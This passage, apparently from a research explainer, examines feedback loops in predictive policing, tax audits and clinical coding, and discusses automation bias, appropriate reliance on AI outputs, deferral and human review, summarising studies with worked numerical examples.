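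The following table shows average results when each round's patrols are allocated according to the previous round's discoveries. It uses rates of 11% and 10% and 1,000 patrols per round.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Discoveries in A | Discoveries in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 524 | 476 | 58 | 48 |
| 3 | 548 | 452 | 60 | 45 |
| 4 | 571 | 429 | 63 | 43 |
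| 11 | 722 | 278 | 79 | 28 |
| 26 | 916 | 84 | 101 | 8 |
| 51 | 992 | 8 | 109 | 1 |

In round 2, the split is exactly right because round 1 sent equal patrols to both districts and so measured them fairly. In each later round, the software counts the same difference again, so the ratio of patrols grows by a tenth. By round 26, the records show about twelve times as much crime in A as in B. Every record is accurate, and a manager who looked only at the records would think the patrols were well placed.

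The speed of the loop depends on how long the police keep old data. If they count every past discovery equally and start from 50 in each district, a million patrols raise A's share only from 50% to about 66%. The proof concerns the very long run, so for small differences it is little guide to any particular year. Real systems usually favour recent data, which speeds up the loop.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

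Ensign and colleagues repair the loop by discarding some discoveries. Before the software records a discovery, it makes a random draw and keeps the discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. It keeps a discovery in A with probability 1 − x and one in B with probability x. The expected change in the share becomes proportional to

xa(1 − x)(1 − x) − (1 − x)bx · x = x(1 − x)[a(1 − x) − bx].

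The bracket is zero when x = a/(a + b), which is 52.4% in the example. The share tends to rise when it is below that value and fall when it is above it, so it settles there.

If 900 of 1,000 patrols have gone to A, they make 99 discoveries, and the 100 patrols in B make 10. The software keeps a tenth of the discoveries from A and nine-tenths of those from B, or 9.9 and 9 on average. This matches the true ratio of the rates, 11 to 10, but the correction discards more than four-fifths of the data. Ensign and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps all the data and divides each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 99/0.9 = 110 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Neither method works if B receives no patrols.

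Their simulations used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for a 2016 article. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) summarises that article, which showed how forecasts based on drug arrests could send more and more police into Black communities. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most records and seven in another area chosen at random, but estimates of drug use implied that the first area had only about 1.6 times as much drug crime as the second. In the urn simulation, all patrols ended up in the first area. With the correction, the proportion of patrols sent there settled near 61%, the area's true share of the crime. The correction also worked on average with PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, although individual runs still varied widely.

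The correction recovers the rate at which officers discover crime, which equals the crime rate only if they look equally hard everywhere. In the tax office, adjusting for the number of reviews would correct for the old auditors' extra attention to restaurants, but not for their labelling of careless bookkeeping as fraud.

Few researchers have tested corrections over many rounds of retraining. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that did, 22 of them on recommender systems.

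### Crimes that residents report

Police forces also learn of crimes from victims and witnesses, who may call from districts without a patrol. If discoveries have weight w and reports have weight 1 − w, and residents report crimes at rates r and s in A and B, the expected change in x is proportional to

w · x(1 − x)(a − b) + (1 − w) · [r(1 − x) − sx].

The first part is the original loop. The second pulls the share towards r/(r + s), the split that the reports indicate. When A has nearly all the patrols, the first part is close to zero, while reports from B keep pulling the share back, so the patrols can no longer end up entirely in A. But if the reports give the correct split, the second part is zero at that split while the first is still positive, so the share settles somewhat too high.

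If the rates of both discoveries and reports are 11% in A and 10% in the other area, weighting discoveries and reports equally gives A 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, A receives about 62%. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, equal weights give one area about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

This assumes that reports reflect crime equally well everywhere. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Akpinar and colleagues that combined simulated crime in Bogotá with the city's actual differences in reporting. Districts where victims reported less had fewer predicted hotspots than their crime justified, even though the forecasts used no data on crimes discovered by police. Reports weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on patrols, but differences in reporting can introduce a separate error.

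Semsar and colleagues replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore to compare PredPol with hot-spot maps, an older method that directs patrols to areas with many recent crimes. With both methods, patrols became more concentrated even when residents reported 40% of crimes, so the feedback loop does not require machine learning. PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five.

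Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster than that of the hot-spot maps and might overtake it in a longer run. On one of their measures, however, the racial gap grew fastest with a short-memory hot-spot map in most settings. In some settings, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the feedback loop depends on the city and its records.

### The Los Angeles trial

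These simulations show only what follows from their assumptions. The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Two of these researchers had helped to develop the algorithm.

Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or from the division's crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The analysis covered 261 days with the analyst's maps and 249 with the algorithm's.

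Neither the ethnic composition of arrests nor the total number of arrests in any division differed significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the boxes, the three divisions together made 326 arrests on the algorithm's days and 169 on the other days, after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. The algorithm's boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes, and their arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

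This is good evidence that replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested from one day to the next. It is weaker evidence about small changes. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of arrests inside the analyst's boxes and 76% inside the algorithm's, but there were too few arrests to distinguish that difference from chance. The number of arrests can also change while the proportions stay the same. Arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182, mostly because arrests of all groups rose there.

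The trial could not test the runaway loop. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so arrests did not feed back into its forecasts as they did in the Oakland simulations. The two maps also alternated within the same divisions, so if patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, the distortion could have affected both maps, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Semsar and colleagues point out that the analysis did not cover where police concentrated after long use of the algorithm.

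Brantingham and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest, and that they could not tell whether arrests were already biased under both maps. They caution that the result may not hold for forecasts based on arrests or on offences that police have more discretion to pursue. Their findings are compatible with those of Ensign and colleagues because the two sets of findings concern different data and lengths of time.

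### AI suggestions in patient records

Accepting a model's suggestions can add false entries to the data. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, describes a German doctor who sees a patient with borderline high blood pressure. The doctor records the code for hypertension because it is the closest available and justifies the visit for billing. A model trained on such records treats the code as ground truth and may suggest it for similar patients. An accepted suggestion looks the same in the records as a code the doctor chose unaided, and the next model trains on both. If a doctor accepts a wrong code without checking it, this commission error becomes a training label.

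Stummer proposes a "circuit breaker" with three steps:

1. The record system tags every entry that began as an AI suggestion, with the model's version, its confidence and whether the doctor changed the suggestion.
2. A monitor tracks the share of tagged entries in the data intended for training, for each model and type of code.
3. If the share exceeds a threshold, automatic retraining stops until people have investigated whether the suggestions are amplifying errors.

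The suggested threshold of 15% is only a starting point. Stummer has not tested the design and knows of no hospital that uses it. The share also measures the influence of suggestions rather than their errors, so many correct suggestions that doctors accept would stop retraining, while a smaller number of wrong ones could pass. Tracking each type of code separately helps to find errors with a shared cause, which did far more damage than scattered errors in Wilson and colleagues' experiments.

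Tags also miss some of the model's influence. A doctor may read a suggestion and then type the same code by hand, which leaves the entry untagged. If the model fails to suggest a diagnosis and the doctor overlooks it too, there is no entry to tag, so omission errors enter the next model's training data unmarked.

### Random audits

The most direct way to fill the gaps in the data is to check some cases that the model did not select. A random audit gives every case a known chance of investigation, whatever its score. In the tax office, reviewers would check some unflagged returns, preferably without knowing which returns the model had flagged. Their verdicts would provide ground truth for a sample of the other 99.5% of taxpayers.

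If the office gives 500 of its 5,000 reviews to random unflagged returns, it spends 250 hours on them and finds three or four frauds on average. At the average success rate, the 500 flagged returns it no longer reviews would have contained 300 frauds, though the loss is probably smaller if the office drops the flagged returns with the lowest scores. Some 496 honest taxpayers also have to undergo a review.

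A small audit also gives imprecise information. Finding four frauds in 500 returns is consistent with a total of about 2,200 to 20,400 missed frauds. Auditing 5,000 returns and finding 35 would narrow the range to 4,900 to 9,700, but it would take as long as the office's entire review programme. Smaller audits can still reveal a large failure, especially if the office combines the results of several years.

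The office can find more missed frauds in the same hours by auditing some groups more heavily. If half of the missed frauds are among the 50,000 unflagged returns with the highest scores, 250 audits there and 250 among the rest would find about 18 frauds instead of three or four. To estimate the total, the office must then weight each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the correction for patrols. Every group needs some chance of selection, including trades that the model rates as low-risk, because an unknown error could persist longest there.

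A tax audit reveals something that has already happened, but a lender can learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid only by making the loan and risking the money. To get similar information, an employer would have to hire people it expects to do badly, and a hospital would have to give some patients tests they probably don't need. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes methods in which the decision-maker deliberately collects these missing outcomes, or labels, and also considers what to do when only old data exist.

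Valdrighi and colleagues offer lenders one alternative. For each refused applicant, they set a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment, and train the model against the less favourable possibility. In a simulated lending market, this worked almost as well as training with every outcome known. But the result depends on reliable bounds, and a range from 0% to 100% is always valid but uninformative. Lenders could help narrow the range by deliberately lending to a few applicants the model would refuse.

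Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges help estimate what would have happened to similar defendants whom strict judges detained. Some researchers also fill in a bad outcome for cases that several decision-makers consistently reject. This is reasonable if the decision-makers judge independently, but if they have all seen the same model's score, their agreement may come from the model, and the filled-in labels would pass its errors on to the next model trained on them.

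## Automation bias and justified reliance

Reviewers who have seen a model's score may agree with it because it influenced them or because it is right. If a tax reviewer upholds 95 of 100 flags, researchers can't tell from the office's records whether the reviewer approved the files unread or read every page and found 95 frauds. Only the unread approvals can be automation bias. Researchers need a way to distinguish and count these cases, and to judge whether the reliance is justified, they need to know when a person should follow a system that is more accurate than they are.

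### Complacency, anchoring, trust and algorithm aversion

Automation bias concerns how people weigh evidence, while complacency concerns how closely they monitor a system. A reviewer who stops opening bank statements after months of accurate flags has become complacent, even if no flag has yet been wrong. Complacency often leads to the weak form of automation bias, in which evidence goes unread. An attentive reviewer can still show the strong form by reading the statements and following the score anyway.

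Anchoring is a pull towards a number that one has seen. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reviewer first puts a trader's undeclared income at £10,000, then sees the model's figure of £30,000 and settles on £20,000, the reviewer has given the model's figure a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with a model's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the on-screen estimates had a weight of 0.44.

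Moving one's estimate toward a model's is not necessarily a mistake, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually reduces error. Anchoring does harm when the model's estimate is poor and people still move toward it. Rosbach and colleagues found that anchoring weakened when the model's estimates were poor, but did not disappear.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as a tax reviewer with too many files might. People may also trust a system highly because it often agrees with them, which doesn't show that they would catch its errors. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot measure automation bias.

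Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people reject an output that is right, or at least better than their own judgement. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written statements, half of them deceptive, with verdicts from a simulated lie detector. Participants followed a detector with 89% accuracy more than one with 54%. But they rejected verdicts more often when the detector displayed high confidence, especially if the verdict was "deceptive". They did so partly because they overestimated their ability to spot lies. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people are reluctant to accuse someone of lying.

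### Counting the cases

Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. To measure it, researchers need the correct answers and, preferably, each person's judgement before seeing the output. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded this initial judgement.

In this imaginary example, a tax reviewer labels 100 returns "fraud" or "honest", then sees the model's label for each and decides again. A full audit later shows which returns were fraudulent.

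| First judgement | Model's verdict | Final decision | Returns | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 57 | No disagreement |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 19 | Reviewer accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Reviewer rejected a correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Reviewer rejected an error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Negative consultation |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Shared mistake |

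The reviewer alone was right on 72 returns, the model alone was right on 80, and the reviewer's final decisions were right on 85. Reliance was appropriate in those 85 cases because the reviewer accepted 76 correct verdicts from the model and rejected nine incorrect ones.

A negative consultation occurs when a person replaces a correct first judgement with a system's wrong output. The table contains six, and their rate depends on the denominator. They make up 6% of all 100 returns, but 40% of the 15 returns on which one was possible because the reviewer was right at first and the model was wrong.

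*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two standard measures of reliance. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a correct initial answer when the system is wrong, here in 9 of 15 cases (60%). Relative AI reliance is how often they correct an initial error when the system is right, here in 19 of 23 cases (83%).

Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 560 assisted judgements, they counted 38 negative consultations, or about 7%, in which a correct first judgement became wrong after incorrect advice. The rate would be higher if they had divided by only the cases where a correct first judgement met incorrect advice. They also counted 29 cases in which a wrong first judgement became correct after correct advice. Some of these changes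 may have had nothing to do with the advice, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next and no group repeated the task without the model.

Researchers disagree about whether the five shared mistakes in the table count as over-reliance. One common method counts them because the final decision matches a wrong output, which would raise the number of accepted errors from six to 11. But the reviewer had already reached the same answer alone, and according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), reliance cannot be inferred when the first judgement matches the advice.

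For the same reason, agreement with a system is not in itself evidence of bias. The reviewer's final decisions matched the model's verdicts on 87 returns, but on 62 of those the reviewer had reached the same decision before seeing the verdict. If a model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time, and a reviewer who accepts every verdict without opening the file will agree 100% of the time. Better evidence comes from comparing reviewers who see the output with similar reviewers who do not, or from checking whether a reviewer rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones.

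### The argument for deferring to a more accurate system

If the model is right more often than the reviewer, it may seem that the reviewer should simply follow it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The aim is to get as many decisions right as possible.
2. The system is right more often than the reviewer on cases of this kind.
3. When the two disagree, the reviewer has no reliable way to tell which of them is right on that occasion.
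4. The reviewer should therefore follow the system in every disagreement.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. In the table, the model was right in 23 of the 38 disagreements, so always following it would give 80 right decisions, while always ignoring it would give 72.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning to set a baseline. Someone who knows only the two success rates does best by always following whichever is right more often. To do better, the person needs information about the individual case. The reviewer in the table had some, since 85 of the final decisions were right, compared with 80 of the model's verdicts. A reviewer who always knew which verdict to choose would have reached 95, because only the five shared mistakes would remain.

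People can fall short of that ideal by following the system too often, too rarely, or on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure these losses separately. The reviewer followed the model in 25 of the 38 disagreements, close to the ideal of 23, so the amount of reliance was about right. But the model was wrong in six of those 25, and the reviewer rejected four good corrections. Telling this reviewer to trust the model less might prevent some of the errors, but would probably cause the reviewer to reject more good corrections too.

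This distinction also helps explain a puzzle that Guo and colleagues describe. People working with a system often do worse than the system alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet most of their mistakes are errors they accepted from the system, which suggests that they rely on it too much. People who have trouble telling good advice from bad can do both.

### When review raises accuracy

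In a yes-or-no task, rejecting an output means choosing the other answer. Suppose that the model is right with probability m, and that the reviewer rejects wrong outputs with probability d and right ones with probability f. Review then corrects a share (1 − m)d of all decisions and spoils a share mf, so it raises accuracy only if

(1 − m)d > mf.

This is equivalent to d/f > m/(1 − m). If m is 0.95, the odds that an output is right are 19 to 1, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. A reviewer who rejects 5% of right outputs must therefore reject more than 95% of wrong ones. If m is 0.80, the odds are 4 to 1, and the same reviewer needs to reject more than 20% of wrong outputs.

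The reviewer in the table rejected nine of the 20 wrong verdicts and four of the 80 right ones, so d was 0.45 and f was 0.05. This raised accuracy from 80% to 85%. With the same d and f, the reviewer would lower a more accurate model's accuracy from 95% to 92.5%.

Suppose instead that a missed error (accepting a wrong output) is ten times as bad as a false alarm (rejecting a right one). This multiplies the left side of the inequality by ten and cuts the required value of d to a tenth of what it was. The table below assumes that f is 0.05.

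| Model accuracy (m) | d must exceed, if costs are equal | d must exceed, if a missed error costs ten times a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | Impossible | 0.495 |

The argument for deferring to a model assumes that the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, which is often not the aim in medicine or criminal justice. A reviewer who lowers the accuracy of a 95% accurate model can therefore still be worth having if missed errors do enough harm.

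The inequality leaves out the reviewer's time, which *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes in an experiment with an AI reviewer. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each uncaught error as ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the AI reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near 4.5%.

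The inequality also assumes only two possible answers. If there are more, rejecting a wrong output improves accuracy only when the reviewer then finds the right answer.

### What an average can hide

The value of m has to come from the cases under review, because an overall average may not describe them. The tax office's model classifies 991,000 of its million returns correctly, an accuracy of 99.1%. But only 60% of its flags are right, so a reviewer with an f of 0.05 improves on the flags if the reviewer rejects more than 7.5% of the wrong ones. A manager who applied the 99.1% figure to the flags would wrongly conclude that they need no review.

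Among the unflagged returns, 99.3% are honest. A reviewer who read them all with the same f would wrongly accuse 49,400 honest taxpayers while looking for 7,000 frauds, so accuracy would fall even if the reviewer found every fraud. Random audits can still be justified, because their purpose is to measure what the model misses.

An average can also hide a setting in which a model fails. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor at another hospital who deferred to the model because of its published accuracy would have used the wrong value of m.

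Reviewers may also have information that the model lacks. A tax reviewer may know that a flood destroyed a restaurant's receipts, and can use that knowledge to reject a wrong flag without rejecting more right ones. The reviewer can then do better than always following the model, even if the model is more accurate on average. But people can overestimate how much they know, just as the participants overestimated their ability to detect lies. The tax office could test whether reviewers' knowledge helps by comparing their past overrides with the results of full audits.

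A model's reliability can change after deployment. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable model may make confident errors on data unlike its training data, and that busy clinicians may not question them. If a model's accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, the d needed to justify review would fall from 0.95 to 0.20, so a decision to stop reviewing could become wrong without anyone noticing.

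Supervisors may never learn how good the system is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people fail to discover whether a machine is better than they are, partly because they do not explore enough. This resembles the selective labels problem, because a supervisor who never tries the alternative does not see its results.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

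The inequality treats d as fixed, but d may fall as the model improves. One reason is the prevalence effect, in which people searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rare. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, note that researchers have found this effect in laboratory tasks, simulated airport screening and breast cancer screening, typically when targets appear in no more than 10% of images. A reviewer who checks 25 outputs a day from a model that is 99.5% accurate will see a wrong one about once every eight working days.

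People also become complacent and are less likely to catch errors when they have competing tasks, when a system has a record of reliability, and at the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. A better model raises the standard that reviewers must meet, but its reliability makes them less likely to meet it.

Paying people to check carefully also becomes more expensive as models become more accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who can either check a model's output or submit it unread. Suppose that a check takes effort that a worker values at £1 and catches 80% of errors, and that the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a check raises the chance of the bonus by 16 percentage points, so a bonus of £6.25 makes the effort worthwhile. If the model is wrong 1% of the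 time, the bonus has to be £125, and the employer will pay it on almost every case, including those that nobody checked. The paper proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the cost grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

### The case for less human review

Some researchers conclude that organisations should rely less on people to check individual outputs, and there is evidence that people often make good systems worse. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, although the combination helps in creating content. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a lie-detection model was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts. *Why are humans still in the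 loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that in medicine, AI systems alone can outperform people who use the same systems on complex reasoning tasks, but accepts that such tests do not cover the full range of clinical work.

The most developed proposal comes from Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that doctors are poorly prepared to ensure that a medical system works safely for each patient. Many lack the time or training to find its errors, and automation bias makes those errors harder to catch. Often no suitable doctor is available. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers, so it does not help patients who have no access to one.

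According to The Regulatory Review, Price wants the US Food and Drug Administration and medical organisations to eventually test AI systems with minimal oversight by clinicians. Such tests would show whether a system is safe where medical expertise is scarce, which a trial cannot show if specialists correct the system's errors. After approval, experts would audit random samples of the system's outputs. Where doctors remain involved, Price wants them to have clearly defined tasks, training and support.

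Others accept much of this criticism but want to improve human review rather than reduce it. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article that lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

Doctors can find it hard to use their authority to overrule an AI tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means extra paperwork and, if the tool was right, harm to the patient and legal liability for the doctor. The doctor may therefore defer to the tool without believing that it is right.

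The dispute is largely about whether better conditions can raise d enough at a cost hospitals can afford. Where specialists are available and a missed error could kill, the required d is low and review is easy to justify. Price's proposal is strongest where the realistic alternative is no specialist care, because a system that makes some errors may still be better for those patients than a long wait.

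The proposal also depends on how well the later audits work. Price (2026) notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors in medical AI often go unnoticed, and that ordinary reporting does not cover problems such as worse performance on specific groups. A small random audit may miss them too. If a system is wrong for 20% of patients in a group that makes up 2% of the total, an audit of 300 cases will include about six of those patients and find one or two errors. Auditors would have to sample such groups more heavily, as the tax office would with its unflagged returns.

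### Letting the system choose which cases people see

Learning to defer is a compromise between checking everything and checking only samples. The system decides most cases alone and refers the rest to a person. In the simplest version, it refers a case when the probability of its top answer falls below a threshold. Other versions also estimate how likely the person is to be wrong, and refer cases where the person is less likely to be wrong than the system.

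Suppose that a model is right on 950 of 1,000 cases, but on only 70 of the 100 where it is least confident. If the reviewer with a d of 0.45 and an f of 0.05 checks only those 100, correct answers among them rise from 70 to 80, and the total rises to 960. Checking all 1,000 would instead lower the total to 925. These figures assume that the reviewer does equally well on the harder cases. Checking only the 100 also leaves 20 errors unreviewed among the cases where the model is more confident.

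Choosing cases in this way changes the mix of cases people see. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods on chest X-rays, with training data in which only 3.2% of scans showed a collapsed lung. When the systems passed about a tenth of all scans to people, they passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. In a separate test on galaxy photographs, one type of galaxy made up about half of the cases passed on. After the researchers made that type rare in the training data, its share rose to about 90% with two of the three methods.

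They then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth", without telling them whether their answers were right. Some participants saw equal numbers of each type, while others saw a 90:10 split favoring one type or the other. People did worse on whichever type was more common. Participants correctly classified 62% of smooth galaxies when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were.

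This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, which would make people miss the rarer type. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the participants behaved like students in a multiple-choice exam who have answered "A" several times in a row and begin to doubt the next "A". In the unbalanced groups, participants who switched answers were more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. That analysis was exploratory, and the participants were not experts, so the explanation remains tentative. Still, it casts doubt on the common design assumption that people's accuracy does not depend on which cases the system sends them.

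Showing people the model's suggestions on the cases it refers to them does not fully solve the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

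Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the cases they receive may be unevenly distributed. A tax office could do this by telling reviewers what share of earlier referrals turned out to be fraudulent, though that figure might anchor their judgments.

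## What experiments show about deference to wrong outputs

Experimenters can observe how people respond to a model's wrong outputs by planting errors or using cases with known answers. In ordinary office work, nobody knows which outputs are wrong until someone investigates them. Every group described below showed some deference to wrong outputs. The rates range from about 4% to 35%, largely because researchers count deference in different ways.

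### Doctors who received flawed advice

In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause (HealthDay, 2023). Two of the cases had no AI prediction and served as a baseline.

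Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Their accuracy was 11.3 points below baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not prevent the loss.

According to The Hospitalist, accuracy here means the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments. A clinician could be wrong by accepting a disease the patient did not have or by dismissing one they did, and the measure covers both errors. It therefore shows the overall harm, but not how many correct judgements the AI overturned.

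Doctors trained in AI can still defer to its wrong outputs. In 2026, Qazi and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* on 44 physicians in Lahore, Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians had access to accurate suggestions for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

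Bihorac (2026) describes one of these errors in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day, and her blood contained antibodies typical of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

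Physicians who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate advice. If every case counted equally and the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, they lost about 23 points on each of those cases. Bihorac points out that the trial cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

Qazi and colleagues' gap of 11.6 points and Jabbour and colleagues' gap of 11.3 come from different comparisons. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians' performance when they saw biased predictions with their unaided performance. Qazi and colleagues had no unaided group, so their gap also includes any benefit from the accurate advice. Comparing good predictions with biased ones in Jabbour's study would give a gap of nearly 16 points.

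### Correct answers that people abandoned

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the 28 experts first made their estimates alone, so the experiment could detect negative consultations, which an average score cannot reveal. The 7% rate of negative consultations covers only commission errors, because the model always displayed an estimate, and only changes that crossed the threshold of 25% tumour cells. It would not include an expert's estimate that fell from a correct 60% to 30%.

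For half of the images, the experts had to answer before a ten-second countdown ended. Time pressure did not change the number of negative consultations, which was 19 out of 280 judgements in each condition. These cases did seem more severe under time pressure, with final estimates an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. But with only 19 cases in each condition and wide variation among them, this difference could easily be due to chance.

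The full set of estimates gives better evidence that time pressure increased reliance. Without the countdown, the model's estimate had a weight of 0.41 in the experts' final answers and their own first estimate had a weight of 0.57. With the countdown, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. Even so, the experts were more accurate with the model than without it. Under time pressure, their average error was 12.2 points with the model and 15.3 points when they worked alone.

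Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a similar before-and-after design to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from nine countries, and all were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

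The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (automation bias) | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (algorithm aversion) | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of automation bias when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

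The last row gives a rate adjusted for factors such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. This rate is about twice the headline rate because it excludes rounds in which the advice was right and there was no error to follow.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both samples, but their figures probably overstate the aversion. The 516 rounds are close to the total number of easier rounds in which the cadets would have received AI advice, so they must include many in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The advice was right in roughly 258 of them, and the cadets kept their answer in 229. Most of those 229 answers were probably already right, since the cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice.

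Rejecting a correct output can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

The cadets clearly showed less automation bias than the public sample, but this doesn't show that military training was the reason. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI had become far more familiar. The public also identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for every other difference between cadets and civilians. Neither group changed their answers significantly more often for an AI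 than for a human analyst.

### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how much deference depends on the adviser being a machine by changing only the stated source of a wrong grade. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade.

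In the harsh version, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was right and the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair grade.

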